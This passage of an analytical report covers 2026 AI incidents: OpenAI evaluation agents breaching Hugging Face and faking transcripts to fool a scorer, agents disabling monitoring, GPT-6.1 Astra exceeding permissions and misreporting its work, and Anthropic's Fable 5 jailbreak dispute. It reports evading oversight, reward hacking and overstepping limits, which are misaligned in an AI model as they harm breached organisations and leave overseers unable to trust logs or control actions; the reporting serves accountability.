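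| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations after repairing the package service |
| 8 | Agents reached the internet and set up a shared message board |
| 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board |
| 11 | Agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets, then ran their own commands on them |
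| 12 | Agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert led OpenAI to a separate break-in on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |
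| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also used stolen credentials at another company and broke into a program that a customer of a third company was running.

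Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, it asked whether it was a victim. OpenAI discovered its own role only because other agents had since taken administrator control of some of its research infrastructure. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, and the two companies' evidence matched.

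OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the outside researchers could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI left the evaluation running for another week.

### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI says that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified vulnerability could not be exploited. Within hours they had worked out how the flags were generated, so they hardly needed to steal any. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. As far as the researchers could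 tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

The agents looked for answers, but they also studied how to fool the scorer. The second is a bigger problem because it gives developers a reason to doubt the results of other evaluations too. If the agents had only looked for answers, OpenAI could go a long way towards preventing a repeat by fixing the impossible tasks.

The accounts also conflict over whether agents altered their own records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The outside researchers found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All of these were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to a different set of logs.

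OpenAI and the outside researchers also give different figures for the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The outside researchers cite an estimate by the ExploitGym team that 30–40% are impossible. Both figures could be right. If OpenAI's version of the test accepted a flag no matter how an agent had obtained it, some models may have received credit for impossible tasks.

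OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents together. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI's own report supports the investigator's view more than the company's. OpenAI deliberately trained its models to be persistent, and it acknowledges that it can't ensure every task is solvable at the scale of its training. Its agents had also been leaving each other messages since May.

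The outside investigation was less independent than its title suggests. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed to the seven questions in advance, including one it had asked to add, and could remove any non-public information from the text. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze transcripts that were too long for people to read in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of that analysis, and the researchers say they could not rule out that it misled them. Still, OpenAI gave them more data whenever they found gaps, and their published findings on the motive and the altered transcripts were less favorable to OpenAI than its own.

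### The warning signs from May to July

The outside researchers were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of earlier incidents, so the evidence on warning signs comes mostly from OpenAI.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a task that needed the internet, tried to get online through the package service and failed | Reports no response |
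| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes on the service | Reports no response |
| 26 May | Agents got online through the service | An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at around this time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service | Did not discover this until 5 July |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
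| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service | Responders found the break-in, took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they knew about |

OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about.

OpenAI now concedes that some of these signs could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them matters for the lawsuit, and the record contains examples of both. In May, one team saw agents online, but the information apparently reached no one else. On 27 June, the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised message board and probing the network, and on-call staff let the test continue.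 That looks like ignoring a warning, although the staff may not have understood how serious it was.

OpenAI's repair work on 5 July was quick and competent. The company fixed the software, told its maker about the flaw and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. But it apparently treated the episode as a software flaw rather than as evidence of how its models behaved. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or did not grasp why it mattered, even though responders had found it a week earlier. Uber had a similar problem in Tempe, where it knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks but had no process for acting on that knowledge.

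The delay may also have made the research model behave worse. OpenAI found that the model had sometimes earned rewards in training by cheating, which made it more likely to cheat again. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where OpenAI stored it and copied it. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Some agents in the July test came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI left both open for weeks, which probably trained the model to look for them.

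### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. No court has tested these allegations.

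Much of the complaint concerns the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. The state says OpenAI gave assurances that it monitored its models robustly, strictly controlled its experiments and ran them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests even though it had evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. The state also cites later events, including OpenAI's disclosure in early October, reported by the Associated Press, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

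The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI has reported more than 80 occasions on which agents slipped out of its control during tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. At the announcement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might include an agent that briefly loaded a forbidden web page. The public can't judge how serious the incidents were without a list of them.

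The state says it can't either. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

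California is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer reached by a misleading statement. Either way, OpenAI probably has more to fear from an order restricting how it trains and tests models than from the penalties.

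### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state can win by proving any one of the three.

To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive ordinary members of the public. It doesn't need to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive them or that anybody relied on what it said. This may be the state's easiest route, because much of the evidence about what OpenAI did is in OpenAI's own report. NPR also reports that after the attack the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI can answer that its assurances were about its products, or that words like "robust" are too vague to be false. Much will depend on the exact wording of each statement, especially whether OpenAI said that it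 monitored research tests.

To prove an unlawful practice, the state has to show that OpenAI broke some other law. The most obvious ones are laws against unauthorised access to computers, since the agents used stolen credentials. But these laws generally apply to people who gain access knowingly, and OpenAI did not know on 11 July where its agents were. The state would have to argue that what OpenAI's staff had learned by 5 July was enough to count as knowledge, or find a law that doesn't require it.

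One of several tests courts have used for an unfair practice weighs the harm to the public against the company's reasons for what it did. OpenAI has a good reason to test whether its models can hack, because it can't choose suitable safeguards for a model without knowing what the model can do. It is much harder to think of a reason to run those tests without watching the agents.

To prove public nuisance, the state must show that the harm to the community affects a considerable number of people, that it is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a real cause of it. Causation is simpler to show than in the ChatGPT suits, since OpenAI has said that its agents carried out the attack and no user's decision came in between. The state's case is weaker on the number of people affected. The attack hit a handful of organisations, and no account describes lasting harm to the public.

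California therefore relies heavily on what could happen next. It says in its complaint that any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet could be at risk, and NPR reports that the state mentions power grids and hospitals. OpenAI will probably answer that a court can't abate a danger the company has already removed. It has shut down the research model, rebuilt the systems the agents broke into and restricted its sandboxes' internet access. The state can point to the incidents that came to light later as evidence that the danger remains.

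### Whether California is singling OpenAI out

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

Other companies have had similar trouble. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic made this public itself, but at least three months after the earliest test. According to NPR, Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

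On 12 November, four days before California acted, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples beyond Hugging Face. It says that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained access to an Australian government health database, and it cites news reports that attribute both to OpenAI. It also describes a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote count data, which the reports it cites attribute to Anthropic's models. None of these four examples involves Google, and NPR doesn't name Google either, so these incidents don't support a claim about "every major AI lab".

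The groups want the court to halt further development at all five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as the state, but unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September.

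OpenAI isn't alone in facing scrutiny, though it is the only one of these companies in California's suit. Its complaint about being singled out has limited value as a legal defence, just as a driver can't usually escape a speeding fine because others were speeding too. Competitors' conduct may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, a similar argument to the one business groups have made for Tesla. But that conduct doesn't help OpenAI against the deception claim, which depends on its own statements, or explain why it let the test continue on 27 June.

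The state also has reasons to look into OpenAI first, since no other known incident involved hundreds of agents cooperating for days, and OpenAI had more warning than most. But OpenAI's objection will become more persuasive if the state never looks into Anthropic's three breaches, which also happened in tests that the developer had set up badly.

### How late outsiders find out

Hugging Face caught its intruders and could respond at once. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to tell it.

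The Australian case suggests how long that can take. California says OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK. The private complaint cites reports by BBC News and the New York Times from 23 September, so the public learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened. The owner of a health database can't check what an intruder copied, warn patients or close the gap until someone tells them about the intrusion. In October, months after the June access, OpenAI said it had notified the organisations affected by its agents' activity.

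European law might not have required anyone to report the attack sooner. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But it defines these mainly by the damage done, such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying private files may not qualify. The Act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. That exemption could cover the OpenAI research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

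The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to make a first report, starting when they become aware that their model was involved. Under that rule, OpenAI's five days to report the Hugging Face attack would have started around 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A developer that monitors its tests badly gets more time to report, so a reporting deadline works properly only alongside a duty to monitor.

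A developer's report also contains only what the developer knows and chooses to include. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents. They would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether agents tried to deceive people. They would also trace the behaviour to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR's work at OpenAI covered much of what happened, but not the cause in training or the planned fixes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

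### Whether suing OpenAI teaches others to keep quiet

OpenAI published a long technical report, let outsiders read unredacted transcripts and told California about more than 80 incidents. The state has used some of that material against OpenAI. A lawyer at a competitor could reasonably conclude that their own company should write less down, let no outsiders review its records and disclose only what a victim has already found.

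The outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from letting researchers in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but if investigators who depend on a company's goodwill soften their language, the public gets a milder account than it would from investigators with a legal right to enter.

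OpenAI's openness was also not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had published its disclosure five days before OpenAI did, and already had evidence pointing to OpenAI's systems. California learned of the 80 incidents while investigating the company. Part of the state's case is that OpenAI disclosed too little, so a developer that responds to the suit by keeping quiet would also be taking a legal risk.

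Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by treating reports of AI incidents much as federal law treats the NTSB's reports on transport accidents like those described earlier. The NTSB's reports can't be used in suits for damages, so people can speak to its investigators with less fear of what a jury will read. Plaintiffs can still prove the same facts from other evidence. Lawmakers could also set much heavier penalties for developers that hide an escape than for those that report one promptly. These changes would protect a developer that comes forward, without excusing one that saw its agents misbehaving and let the test continue.

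## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release shelved after internal safety tests

In June 2026 OpenAI let a hacking test continue after its staff had traced suspicious network activity to the agents in it. Three months later, results in its own tests led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship release planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September.

### What the tests found

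OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks.

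Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not name them. Jain said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done, so the two evaluations probably measured those things.

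The model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", giving up less often when a task became hard. She described a trade-off in which a model that keeps trying when it is blocked may also keep trying when somebody set the block on purpose. OpenAI had seen this in July, when a research model it had trained for persistence ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

After a 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other results looked good. It appears to have kept that promise here, but nearly all the public evidence comes from Jain's interview. Press accounts don't include scores or a pass mark, or identify who made the decision.

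It is also unclear how high a standard GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, had set. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be right, because the tests differed. If AISI's result is representative, though, a model could match GPT-6 Astra and still behave badly.

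### The successor

OpenAI later released two cheaper models in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November, seven weeks after the Journal's story, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It is unclear from press accounts whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a retrained version of the shelved model or a different one.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as more dangerous than GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model is rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and is the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for users' "hardest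 projects", the kind of work OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra to do.

Early testers complained that the new models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed some testers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping too soon is the opposite of the fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may have traded some persistence for restraint, though a few complaints are weak evidence for that. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safety tests covered the last-minute changes.

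### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI had already slowed its work several times that summer.

| Date in 2026 | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking ability | Paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | The same concern, a month after the Hugging Face attack | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
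| 1–3 September | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical | Began releasing it, with the most advanced hacking features limited to a small group |
| 20–25 September | An agent in training got around its internet block | Stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | Confirmed that it had shelved the October release |

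OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow Astra's release may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing at the same time. The training pause of 18 August covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI let its largest run go ahead on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

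These pauses were short, and OpenAI never said it would abandon GPT-6 Astra. The company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to lift the halt that a Critical rating requires. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safety work addressed malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. So the test result changed what OpenAI released and who could use all of it.

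OpenAI appears to have learned something from July by the time of the September incident. In September, an agent that should have been offline exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the model involved in September was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

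### Mythos Preview: release to a chosen few

Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including code that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic judged models of this class too dangerous for the general public.

Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies followed. Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which the government approved. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications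 company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Anthropic clearly acted on its test results here, and the restriction went well beyond an ordinary delay. But restricted access can expand until it restricts little, and Anthropic controlled most of that expansion. A developer that limits access because of a dangerous capability should also say what would justify adding the next group of users.

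### Who took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. A few Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic switched both versions off three days later.

The US government forced the suspension, and Anthropic objected. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on 11 June, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

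The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, says the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source at Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to remove both models and received no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

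Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and that the disclosed bypasses had produced harmless answers or minor findings. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), AISI's researchers had extracted malicious answers within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps with tools. AISI called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic's claim was accurate but left out how close testers had come.

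Anthropic has the better case on Amazon's finding itself. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model tested could also reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions and that the government's response was out of proportion. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had been overconfident and would have avoided the order by taking the finding seriously.

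### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown probably made the model itself only slightly safer.

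The government gained a classifier, and Anthropic also promised it earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to help its evaluators, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. According to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick described his department's work as helping to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

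The dispute also exposed a gap in how developers and governments judge jailbreaks. They had no shared scale of severity, and one source told Axios that such a scale might have avoided the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
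- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's comparisons are right. With a scale agreed in advance, the government would have had something to check in June, rather than the company's assurance that the problem was minor.

### Anthropic loosens its pledge

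Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in September 2023. The policy later included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

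A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while an equally capable and less careful rival continues, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses influence. But the new policy no longer promises a pause when competition is close, which is when developers face the most pressure to ignore a bad result. The policy also makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its estimate of a rival's progress, and outsiders can hardly check that estimate.

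Anthropic also changed the wording of two danger thresholds, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, since Anthropic also said they may give such attackers significant uplift.

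The old wording had a weakness, since almost any capable research assistant gives an expert significant help with something. The new wording describes a more dangerous ability, but that ability is no easier to measure. Most participants in one of Anthropic's biology scenarios said they had needed Mythos 5.2 to finish in time, but it is unclear how many would have to say so before a model counts as a substitute for an expert.

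### The contractor conversations

Anthropic's 186-page August report discloses a safeguard failure that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on those conversations because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

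Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations and found no clear misuse. That is reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed little. Anthropic concluded that other, similar failures were now more likely to exist.

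The discovery also undermined Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which had rated this kind of risk very low without considering the contractor platforms, a large part of the company's operation. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to low.

The August report also raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents. None of the report's four risk ratings was above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the report.

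Anthropic also printed criticism of the report. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions. The review called the draft largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fully addressing them.

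A 24-minute review by the company's own model cannot replace an outside audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, can demand such an audit but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless credits the company for disclosing alarming things it did not have to, on the assumption that it hasn't silently left out the worst.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, but Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests, so it can't be counted as a release that bad results stopped.

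### Telling a heeded result from a moved threshold

A developer heeds a bad result when it keeps the rule and changes the model, the safeguards or the release plan. If it changes the rule so that the same result becomes acceptable, it has moved the threshold. It may have a good reason, because early thresholds were often crude, but changing a rule after seeing a model's scores is more suspect than changing it before testing.

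To tell the difference, an outsider would need the rule as it stood before the test, with its date, and the test's name, method and score. If the developer later releases a fixed model, the outsider would also need that model's score on the same test. If the developer has changed the rule, it should say what the old rule would have required. Records of who decided and who objected would also help. An outside evaluator could confirm sensitive details without publishing them.

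By this standard, Anthropic's threshold change is easier to examine than OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic published the new wording and admitted that its models may provide significant uplift, so a reader can see what the change did. Press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra contain no rule, test name or score. OpenAI probably heeded the results. But unless it identifies the tests and publishes both models' scores, the public can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that its predecessor failed or whether OpenAI applied a lower bar in November.

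### Publicity, competition and liability

Publicity seems an unlikely reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because hearing that a model was "more deceptive than its predecessor" could put off developers who were about to trust OpenAI's models with their work. A sceptic could still point to the timing. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, in the same month that Altman had joined calls for slower AI development, so it showed the company acting on its words.

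The competitive explanation has more evidence behind it. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, within weeks. By OpenAI's figures, the replacement beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so the company may have lost little by waiting. Limited access to Mythos Preview may likewise have made Anthropic's product more desirable to large customers. Neither point shows that the safety results were a pretext. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing hard tasks, which customers pay for.

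Liability probably mattered too. By late September, OpenAI was facing lawsuits over deaths and scrutiny of the Hugging Face attack. If it had released a model that failed its own tests and that model had then overstepped its authority and harmed a customer, the failed tests could have helped the customer win punitive damages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public. That gave them reason to avoid both another incident and delays.

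None of these motives would make the decision a bad one. If fear of a lawsuit makes a company listen to its testers, the law is having some of its intended effect. Motives matter more for predicting what the company will do next time. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it had another flagship on sale and its safety record was under close public scrutiny. It would lose much more by shelving a model after a rival had taken the lead and with no replacement nearly ready.

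## How often developers skip or withhold evaluations, and why

A journalist, a regulator or a victim exposed most of the cases so far, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice is. Three studies have compared developers more systematically, but they relied mostly on what the companies published, so they can show how often developers fail to publish evaluations but not how often they fail to run them.

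### Three attempts to measure it

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs internal red-teaming, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

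The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, did worst with 13%. Companies scored much lower on testing than on describing what their models can do.

| What the company published evidence of | Companies (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 |
| Its safety evaluations | 5 |
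| Red-teaming of every risk named in the commitments | 2 |

A company that reports its model's capabilities is also advertising the model, which probably explains the 16 out of 16.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, scored what developers promise in 12 published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low and the standard is demanding, but a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

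No framework scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of danger not already on the developer's list. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o in 2025, when its release process had no test for sycophancy. The sample also leaves out six companies that had promised to publish a framework but had not done so.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for its summer 2026 index. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence was gathered up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. No company got higher than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

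The index also records which companies published dangerous-capability tests for their flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reported tests for hacking and for biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral reported no details of such tests. Z.ai did report that its model GLM-5 scored 43% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software, but it presented the score as an achievement, whereas Anthropic uses the same test to judge how dangerous its models are.

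The next table compares the five developers that published dangerous-capability tests.

| Developer | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |

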